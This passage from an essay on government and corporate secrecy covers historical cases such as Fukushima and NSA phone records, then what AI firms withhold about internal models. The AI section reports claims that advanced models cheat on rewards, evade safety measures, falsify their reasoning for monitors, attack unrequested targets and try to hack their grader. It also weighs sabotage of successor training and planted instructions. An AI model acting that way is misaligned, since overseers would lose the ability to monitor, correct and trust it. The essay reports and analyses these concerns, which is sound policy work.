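People near the plant reacted better than a fearful official might have expected, although one local member of Parliament complained that they had no confidence in Penney's committee. Macmillan praised their "absence of alarm". Arnold credits Gethin Davey, the works manager, who had spent years explaining the plant at local meetings. After the fire, he and his staff talked to miners and farmers again. According to Windscale's chief medical officer, people were less anxious about the accident the further they were from London.

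### The Fukushima forecasts

In 2011 the Japanese government had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material from a damaged reactor. The earthquake of 11 March had cut off the data on how much was escaping from the Fukushima plant, so technicians ran the system with an assumed leak of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount of radioactivity. The resulting maps showed the direction of the plume but not how large a dose anyone would receive. A leak a billion times larger would multiply the dose at each place by a billion without changing the pattern on the map.

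Fear of panic and fear of blame are the usual explanations for why the public didn't see these maps. According to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*, a government adviser, Toshiso Kosako, said that the prime minister's office didn't want responsibility for costly evacuations if the estimates later proved doubtful. The government's own inquiry gave a third explanation in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*. It said that agencies thought maps without real doses were useless, so in the first days none of them considered publishing the maps or using them to plan evacuations. On 16 March the science ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission was now responsible for the system, but the commission didn't understand that it had taken over.

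Part of the record suggests that officials feared the public's reaction. The science ministry had also run a worst-case forecast, in which everything in the reactors escaped at once. The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) reported that an internal document dated 19 March said this forecast "could by no means be released to the public". In April officials planned to withhold some of the other calculations because they thought people would find them confusing. The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, overruled them on 25 April, and the results were online by 3 May.

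The inquiry also withdrew some evidence for this explanation. Its interim report had quoted an official as warning that releasing the worst-case forecast could cause "unnecessary confusion". Other people at the meeting then effectively denied that the official had said this, and the inquiry deleted the passage because it could no longer tell whether anyone had. Even an official investigation that interviews witnesses within months can fail to establish why officials withheld information.

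The worst-case forecast showed a release that hadn't happened, so there was some reason to withhold it until someone could explain it. That reason did not apply to the hourly maps. For most of the first two days they showed the plume heading out to sea, but on the afternoon of 15 March they showed it turning west and northwest. That day the town of Namie was moving its residents northwest to the city of Nihonmatsu, and many people from Minamisoma were heading for Iitate and Kawamata. The inquiry concluded that those who left from about three o'clock onwards had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

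Fukushima Prefecture could have warned residents. It had asked for the forecasts on the night of 12 March and received them by email, according to *The Prometheus Trap / Men in Protective Clothing-2*. It didn't use them, and at some point somebody deleted the message. The mayor of Namie asked, "Isn't this murder?" when a prefectural official came to explain this to the town on 20 May.

The physical harm now looks much smaller than he feared, though nobody knew this on 15 March. In late March, officials measured radiation in the thyroids of children from the areas of most concern and found none above the screening level. Ten years after the accident, a United Nations scientific committee reported finding no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. Evacuation was also dangerous, and dozens of patients died during or soon after the rushed evacuation of nearby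 hospitals. Those deaths show why officials had good reason not to tell more people to leave, but the danger of evacuating did not justify hiding the wind direction from people who were already leaving.

### The phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials kept the programme secret, arguing that terrorists would change how they communicated if they knew about it.

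In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records, but the government didn't confirm it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden already knew the answer. Clapper replied, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly". Three months later *The Guardian* published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Clapper apologised to the Senate for his answer, which he called "clearly erroneous".

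In February 2014 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, told *The Daily Beast* that the government should have disclosed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records right after the September 11 attacks, and explained why it was needed and what safeguards it had. If it had, he said, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had." He still thought the programme was worthwhile and expected that people would have accepted it. His account makes it hard to believe that the programme could work only in secret, and suggests that officials had never seriously tested the prediction that disclosure would do harm.

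Clapper may have been too optimistic about public support. In a Pew Research Center poll just after the leak, 56 per cent of Americans found the tracking of phone records acceptable, but the opposition was large and included people with serious legal arguments. Secrecy had delayed that dispute for more than a decade. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

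The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

### Codes and bombs

British codebreaking in the Second World War is a strong example of secrecy that served its stated purpose. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park worked to read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. If the Germans had found out, they would have changed their system. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, the codebreakers could not read those submarines' messages again until December. Allied shipping losses were very heavy that year.

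Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president in 1944, learned that the United States had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He could have used this against President Roosevelt, but he kept quiet after the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, wrote to him explaining that Japan was still using the same codes. A rival's agreement to keep a secret is much better evidence that the secrecy was justified than the word of the people who would benefit from the secrecy.

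Even justified secrecy tends to last longer than the reasons for it. Britain allowed a full account of its work breaking Enigma only in 1974. The American army's project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables, later called Venona, stayed secret until 1995, although Soviet spies had told Moscow about it by 1949. For more than 40 years, Americans argued over who had spied for the Soviet Union without seeing some of the best evidence.

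The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also had real enemies to hide its work from. It succeeded with Germany and Japan but not with the Soviet Union, whose spies included the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied an American design. Harry Truman knew less about the project than Fuchs did while he was a senator, having agreed in 1943 to stop asking about its factories. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

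Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the U.S. government published the Smyth Report, a long technical account of the Manhattan Project. It explained the general science but left out how to build a bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it partly because he thought citizens had to understand atomic energy to make decisions about it. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein shows that the report served secrecy as well as openness, because it defined what scientists could discuss and, by implication, what they could not.

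Wellerstein argues more broadly that nuclear secrecy was never a settled system that everyone in government supported, and that officials and scientists kept arguing about what citizens could be told. In November 1945, a panel under the physicist Richard Tolman advised that disclosing what had to stay secret for the moment would benefit the nation in the long run, by which it meant years, not decades (ACHRE). David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, thought a democracy could not make good decisions about a weapon it knew almost nothing about, though he led the agency that hid the plutonium injections.

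The case of the American nuclear stockpile shows why arguments about secrecy were difficult. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, far fewer than most people assumed. Publishing the number would have revealed to Stalin how weak the country's main deterrent was. The government gave this as its reason for hiding the number, and it was the real reason. But the secrecy still harmed the public, because almost nobody in Congress could judge whether a defence policy that relied on those bombs made sense.

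### Secrecy as a kind of regulation

In 1997 a congressional commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation that restricts what people may know rather than what they may do. People can read an ordinary regulation, estimate the burden it puts on them and campaign against it, but they can't see how much secrecy there is or what it covers. Officials are likely to classify too much, because classifying a document has almost no downside for them and the losses fall on others.

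Officials made about 400,000 decisions in 1995 to classify something as "top secret", a label meant for information whose release would cause exceptionally grave damage to the country. Most of these decisions only carried an existing secret into a new document, but it is still hard to believe that so many involved information that dangerous. The commission accepted that some secrecy saves lives. It argued that officials would protect the important secrets better if there were fewer of them, since people stop respecting a label that is used too often. It wanted a law that would make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure and would end most secrecy after ten years unless an agency renewed it. Congress didn't pass one, and presidents still set most of the classification rules.

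In 1971, Erwin Griswold, the Nixon administration's solicitor general, asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. He gave the justices a sealed list of 11 items that he said would do serious harm if published, but the Court ruled against him. In 1989 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security from the publication" and that people who classify documents are mainly concerned with embarrassment to the government.

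The White House tapes support his account of the motive. The day after the first article appeared, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, feared what the public would conclude from true information. He told the president that the ordinary person would take a simple lesson from the article, that "you can't trust the government".

The publication proved harmless, as Griswold claimed, but Daniel Ellsberg, the leaker, had already removed what he considered the most sensitive part. He kept four volumes on secret peace negotiations from the newspapers because he didn't want to disrupt diplomacy.

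### What famous cases can't show

The plutonium injections and the Penney report are famous because they were scandals. Historians and journalists have much less reason to write about a file that officials classified properly and later released. Counting well-known cases will therefore exaggerate how often officials misuse secrecy, perhaps greatly.

Suppose a government keeps 10,000 secrets and 100 of them hide misconduct. If half of those 100 become famous, but only one in 200 of the legitimate secrets does, the famous cases will include 50 scandals and about 50 legitimate secrets. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that half of all secrets hide misconduct, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

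Other biases work in the opposite direction. The agencies that kept the secrets also decide what to declassify, and they can destroy papers or never write them. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered the destruction of most of the files on MKUltra, a programme of drug experiments on unwitting people. Haywood's memo is unusual mainly because he wrote down his reasons, where a more careful official would have left only a "secret" stamp.

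A better method is to have someone independent check a sample of secrets. The US government's Information Security Oversight Office did this in 2006, after agencies had quietly removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives. Of the 1,353 records it examined, about 64 per cent met the standard for classification, 24 per cent clearly did not, and 12 per cent were questionable.

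These figures can't be applied to government secrets in general, because the records were mostly old and had already been open to the public. The auditors checked whether each record qualified as secret, not why someone had wanted to hide it. The audit would therefore count a harmless memo stamped secret out of habit, which wastes money, the same as one stamped to avoid a lawsuit, which is an abuse of power. But the results fit neither the view that official secrecy is mostly a cover for wrongdoing nor the view that officials can be left to apply the rules unsupervised.

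## What AI companies and governments keep back about unreleased models

Historians can compare the Atomic Energy Commission's public statements about the plutonium injections with its internal memos, because the government eventually opened the files. No AI company has opened its files in that way. Outsiders have to rely on public statements, interviews, leaks and gaps in what the companies publish. These show which reasons people give, but not what executives believe in private.

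| Reason | What people keep back because of it | Who gives the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Models that can find software flaws or help make weapons | Companies and governments, openly |
| Rivalry | Training methods, data, customer lists | Companies, sometimes openly |
| Loss of control | Models that researchers struggle to contain in tests | Mostly staff, often anonymously |
| Public reaction | News about how fast AI is advancing and what it will do to jobs | Mostly critics, who attribute it to the companies |

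Companies and governments often give several reasons at once for withholding information about AI models, and not all of those reasons are that the public isn't ready for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety for withholding the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it built the training dataset.

### Researchers who didn't want to alarm the public

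Some of the clearest evidence of fear of public reaction comes from researchers who thought a company had said too much. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it wanted to warn people outside the field as well as inside it, and some AI researchers resented this. One wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained the decision badly and to the wrong audience, the media. Another complained that reporters can't resist a story about AI being scary, and that OpenAI had made it easy for them to write one.

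These critics treated the public's opinion of AI as something one laboratory could damage for the whole field. If people got too excited and the technology then disappointed them, research funding might dry up, as it had in earlier "AI winters". One researcher compared each exaggerated claim to credit card debt that the industry would have to repay. Researchers were less explicit about why they didn't want people to be frightened, but funding may have been part of the reason. One objected to describing AI lip-reading as a surveillance tool because that would make it hard to raise funds to develop it for patients with impaired speech.

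A PhD student at the University of Cambridge told an interviewer that there were two conversations about the risks and future of AI, a quiet one among researchers and another for the public. The student said that researchers were happy to teach people that current AI systems often fail and don't deserve much trust, but that it was far more controversial to tell them that the speed of progress was itself a danger.

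This resembles the belief found in some secret programmes that ordinary people will misread what specialists can discuss calmly. But a few interviews and tweets from around 2020, many of them by people with no model to hide, are weak evidence about AI companies today. The critics were also partly right, since GPT-2 did less harm than OpenAI had feared. The view of those who wanted to play down the speed of progress has held up less well.

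A company can also claim to have heard from the public when it hasn't. Later in 2019 Salesforce released a text generator called CTRL after a review by the Partnership on AI, an organisation with many non-profit members. Salesforce's researchers wrote that the experts they consulted drew on processes that "incorporate a broad set of values from across society". But the Partnership's staff had given them a list of questions, such as why, in a year's time, they might regret publishing. The researchers answered privately, which was the kind of reflection Bok had warned about, and Salesforce kept the answers confidential. The member organisations took no part, and the staff never recommended releasing the model.

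### Kokotajlo's forecast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI the year before, predicted that company leaders would hide much more. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* sets out his reasoning. He guessed that three to nine months already passed between when a company first had a major new ability and when it announced it. He thought leaders would try to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, secret for longer while they used it to build stronger systems.

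He expected them to fear a public backlash, "general chaos", and competitors who would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. A leader who withholds information for fear of chaos is judging that the public is not ready for it. One who fears being shut down is protecting himself or herself, but could easily mistake this for concern about the public's readiness.

Kokotajlo thought that even leaders with the worst intentions would tell the White House about the secret project. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, with hardly anyone to point out their mistakes.

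He had once favoured secrecy himself, because he thought openness would start a race that the least careful company would win. He gave three reasons for changing his mind:

- The race was happening anyway, and China would probably find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't. The Manhattan Project had likewise kept its secrets from Congress but not from Stalin.
- He had treated openness as all or nothing, with published weights at one end and silence at the other.
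- He had worried too little about power. He used to think it was enough for good people to build AGI first, but he came to expect that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

Under Kokotajlo's compromise, companies would keep model weights away from terrorists but publish their best internal test scores and explain in public why they believe they aren't endangering anyone. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and employees could criticise the company's safety case without asking permission. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he thinks leaders tend to exaggerate this drawback.

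By late 2026 the forecast looks partly right. The strongest models are internal, but their existence is public knowledge, and a company trying to hide such a model would not have let an employee present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with it. This shows only that the companies advertise some successes, since a completely hidden model would not appear in the evidence.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

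The employees in the Mills report of 24 November 2026, which drew on more than two dozen sources, were worried mainly about losing control. Many of them no longer believe that their companies can safely release their best internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before answering, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or produce a false version for the people monitoring them.

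Worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than satisfied ones, so the report can't show how common these fears are. But in the replies it quotes, the companies don't deny the problem. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

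The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports Anthropic's point. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models, so keeping them off the market did not protect the organisations they attacked. Ball (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

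The staff's fear is about the models, not about whether the public could cope with hearing about them. The same sources also feared that executives would put profits before safety, which is a reason not to leave the decision to executives alone.

### Amodei's waiting period

Companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human guidance, the successor would build the next one, and so on.

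On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period for companies that train a significantly more capable model. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down.

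Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

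The measures may have modest effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
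| 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same method, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low and stresses that the estimates for a legal waiting period are very uncertain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher, comparing Anthropic to someone who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

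A waiting period alone would not make a company tell anyone about the model. But other parts of Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents.

### Patel's argument

Two days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argued that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Claude Mythos 5 for AI research until about September, 90 days after Fable 5 came out.

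Patel objects to a company using a model to create a more powerful one when it thinks the first is too dangerous for the public. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He doesn't want companies to release every model as soon as they have trained it, and he accepts that they need time to build safeguards. The public version could even refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up.

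The argument depends on his claim that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another. This isn't quite right, because a model that is safe when used by well-meaning people can still be unsafe to release to everyone. Suppose a model never misbehaves unprompted, but one in a million attempts to trick it into helping with a weapon succeeds. If hostile users make ten million attempts a year, about ten will succeed, whereas none will if only the company's researchers have access and they never try. The company would then have a good reason to keep the model internal, and it could consistently let the model build another.

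The model itself might instead be at fault, sabotaging one in every 100,000 tasks no matter who assigns them. A company that gave it ten million tasks a year could then expect about 100 acts of sabotage, perhaps including some in the training of the next model. Restricting the model to trusted staff would not prevent this sabotage. Patel's argument works in this case, which is closer to what Mills's sources described. They said the models were hard to control in the companies' own tests, with no hostile customer involved.

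The two kinds of danger also overlap. Companies have spies and disgruntled employees among their staff, and an AI agent working inside a company may read web pages and code by strangers, who can plant instructions in them. Patel adds that a monitoring system that can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon is unlikely to catch models sabotaging the data for their successors. That is plausible, though a company can watch its own research much more closely than it can watch millions of customers.

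*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) is mostly sympathetic to Patel's proposal, though its author would prefer to stop work on stronger models altogether. Patel's essay had made him more favourable to releasing very powerful models, but he doubted that a trouble-free release would show that a model could safely be used to build its successor. Patel's concession that the public version may refuse to do advanced AI research strengthens this doubt, because 90 days of public use would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that research.

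Patel expects that releasing a model would alert the public and governments to what AI companies have, and make it harder for one company to gain enormous power unnoticed. But publishing test results and giving outside researchers access, as Kokotajlo suggested, could do much of this without giving hostile users the model.

Patel also predicts that companies will hold back more over time, partly because of how the public might react. If every release visibly puts more people out of work, companies may worry that governments and voters will punish them for releasing models but not for using the same models internally. He says the data don't yet show AI doing whole white-collar jobs. Like Kokotajlo, he is guessing what executives will want. The reaction he describes also differs from panic, since people who vote to restrict a technology that is taking their jobs may understand it well.

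### What company leaders tell the public

AI company leaders keep telling the public alarming things, which is the best evidence against a shared belief that the public isn't ready for full information. In May 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay about imminent dangers from AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

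In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks even when people accused it of hype and "doomerism". OpenAI's critics wanted the opposite in 2019. Amodei would be unlikely to publish so much frank discussion of AI if he thought it would cause chaos.

However, a company risks much less by giving a general warning than by making a specific admission. It can say that AI may destroy jobs without committing to publish an internal forecast of which jobs and when. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. If the sources were right, OpenAI worried less about alarming people than about giving them evidence to use against it.

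Companies also publish safety reports, and Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. Amodei pointed out their limit in the September essay, in a passage Ball quotes: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company can leave the most important result out of a long report, and readers have no way to tell.

### Late reports and a falling score

Companies publish some safety reports weeks after a model's release, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and never publish others. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI said it didn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Transformer noted that some people defended Google on the grounds that its promise to the White House didn't require it to publish the report on launch day. Until the report came out, though, nobody outside Google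 could tell whether the company had tested the model at all.

These gaps are more likely due to haste than to fear of the public, since a company that feared people's reaction to a model would not have put it on sale. But the gaps affect outsiders in the same way whatever the motive. OpenAI's own tests did not catch that an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and Transformer argued that outside experts might have spotted the problem.

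The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have published since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

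The average score fell partly because the test got harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as it had in 2024 could have scored lower. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, so the two years' averages cover different groups. A good score was still possible under the stricter criteria, since AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

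Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from an excellent one. Companies that put more effort into preparing their disclosures also scored considerably higher. These results suggest indifference and commercial caution more than a belief that people couldn't handle the information. Few people would panic if they learned what a training dataset contained. The index mainly covers models that companies have put on the market, so it provides little information about internal models.

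### The testing framework nobody can read

In early August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before their release. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out.

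The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group argued that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

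The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the index:

| Records | Pages | Legal grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberation |
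| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

None of these grounds is that the public would panic or misunderstand. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing a list of organisations with early access to a model that finds software flaws would help hackers choose targets and reveal companies' customers to their competitors. The case for hiding the framework itself is weaker. A rival state might learn what the tests look for, and a developer might use the details to prepare a model to pass them. But companies presumably need to know the rules to follow them, and the government said it couldn't separate out a single harmless passage from the 60 pages.

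The government identified the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for the framework. By withholding it, the government has kept the public from learning what law it is acting under. Gutmann and Thompson's criterion allows a government to hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and the framework fails that test even though its existence is public. Amodei's proposal would let the government block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland).

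A court could still order the government to release some of the pages. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them.

### Safety advocates who soften their message

Some people who campaign about AI risk have their own version of the readiness argument. They privately think companies should stop trying to build AGI, but publicly support milder measures because they fear officials would dismiss them as cranks. In October 2023 Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy attacked this practice in an essay, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". Leahy was the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and he and Alfour had since founded an AI safety company, Conjecture. They argued that softening the message misleads the public and defeats its own purpose, because if everyone who wants companies to stop hides that view, each of them will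 think hardly anyone agrees.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the related argument in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger" (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker. He argued that officials will conclude the danger is a fringe worry if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, but that the same claim sounds reasonable when stated plainly. Soares relied on his own experience of such conversations, and people who agree to meet him may be unusually open to his views.

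People can sound moderate without hiding anything. An advocate who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely would mislead people by sounding certain of it. Campaigners who support a modest law because it can pass don't deceive anyone, as long as they answer honestly when asked whether it is enough.

Participants in an online discussion of AI safety disagreed about whether the public should leave such decisions to experts. One opposed this because people who have devoted their careers to AI weigh its risks and benefits very differently from people who just want to live well and hope the same for their children. Another replied that the public's response was hard to predict, because people who came to believe that AGI would either kill everyone or solve all their practical problems might just as easily demand faster development as a ban. This uncertainty also weakens the case for softening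 the message, since nobody can reliably choose a message for effects they can't predict.

### How far the comparison with secret programmes holds

In an AI company, as in a secret weapons programme, a small group decides how dangerous the work is, and the same people gain if it continues. But the government funds a weapons programme, while a company has to attract customers and investors, so it has a reason to show off even unreleased models. Anthropic has also owed its investors regular disclosures since its shares began trading in November.

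Commercial pressure leads companies to disclose mainly their successes, and that pressure may weaken. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked letter from an investment fund estimating that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. A company that gains more from using its best model than from selling it has less reason to disclose what the model can do.

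No classification law covers a company's ordinary records. An employee who leaks them risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but usually not prosecution under the laws that protect national security secrets. But classification rules also limit how long officials may keep a document secret and for what reasons, and citizens can sue for government records. Companies face some newer disclosure laws but have no general duty to open their old files, so a future historian may find no AI equivalent of Haywood's memo.

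Staff at AI companies can also speak more freely than people in secret programmes. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know what they were building, whereas more than two dozen people were willing to talk to Mills about the strongest models. Companies have tried to limit what staff say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned.

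These differences shrink when governments and companies keep secrets together. AI companies hold the 28 messages about trusted partners, but the government now says that revealing them could gravely damage national security.

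## Tests that separate caution from unaccountable control

Outsiders usually can't read what an institution withholds, but they can examine how the institution withholds it. Seven questions help them tell caution from unaccountable control, and they can answer most of them without seeing the secret. Someone acting in bad faith can pass any one of these tests fairly easily, so no single answer settles a case.

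Four sets of rules already contain parts of the tests. Executive Order 13526 sets the US government's rules for classifying information. The Freedom of Information Act, as amended in 2016, governs when US agencies may refuse a request for records. The Tshwane Principles are a non-binding model for national laws on security secrets. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres published them in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. SB 53, a California law in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report certain incidents.

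### Does the withholder name a specific harm?

Anyone who withholds information should be able to say what harm would follow its disclosure and who would cause it. Outsiders can assess a ministry's claim that hackers would use a software flaw against hospitals before anyone could repair it, but not a claim that people aren't ready. Knowing whom the ministry fears also helps outsiders decide what evidence to ask for. If it fears criminals, it should show how much the information would add to what they can already find, and if it fears ordinary residents, it should show how residents have behaved in similar cases.

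The 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act put a version of this test into US law. Before then, an agency could refuse to release a record simply because it fell under one of the act's nine exemptions. An agency may now withhold a record only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest" that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied this standard to FBI files about an agent who had posed as a journalist. The FBI argued that releasing the files would discourage frank discussion. The court accepted this argument for emails in which senior officials debated undercover tactics, because the harm was plain from the context. It rejected the argument for draft reports because the FBI had offered only general statements that could have applied to any draft.

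But anyone can invent a specific harm, and government lawyers soon learn which ones courts accept. The harm may also be real but tiny, or come from only two pages of a 200-page file. Whoever withholds the information should therefore estimate how likely and how bad the harm is, and identify the pages that would cause it. Even an honest withholder may be unable to prove the harm safely, since describing a new way to attack a power grid in enough detail to convince the public might teach it to an attacker.

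### Do people know that there is a secret?

One test is whether outsiders can tell that information is being withheld. Deep secrets fail this test because outsiders don't know they exist. California's SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring AI developers to disclose redactions in the safety documents they publish. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and investigators can ask for it later.

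The law requires much less disclosure for internal models. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model to others, but an internal model has no release day. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so Californians cannot use that law to obtain them.

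A government or company can pass this test by announcing a secret so vaguely that people learn only that it keeps secrets, which almost everyone already knows. It can also mark every minor redaction in a published report while never writing down what it most wants to hide.

### Would a partial, delayed or tiered disclosure do?

Anyone who withholds information after considering only full publication and complete secrecy hasn't shown that complete secrecy is necessary. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency that can't release a whole record to consider releasing part of it and to take reasonable steps to separate the harmless passages. The classification order's preference for moving sensitive passages into an addendum serves the same purpose. By both standards, the White House needs a good explanation for refusing to release even one of its 60 pages on AI testing.

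Telling some people earlier than others is often the best compromise when the danger is misuse. Transformer argued that a company whose model can explain new routes to a biological weapon should tell biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. The experts could then start preparing defences without the company revealing anything to terrorists.

Delay is much harder to justify when the information is a warning. The Tshwane Principles call on governments to disclose any information that could help the public understand or limit an imminent threat to health, safety or the environment.

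An institution acting in bad faith usually passes this test by releasing only the flattering part. Harold Macmillan's shortened account of the Windscale fire, for example, left out the criticism of how the Atomic Energy Authority was run. Tiered disclosure has a similar weakness, because the withholder chooses who gets the information. Outsiders can ask whether the people who most need to act on the information have received the part they need.

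### Can someone independent see everything, and speak?

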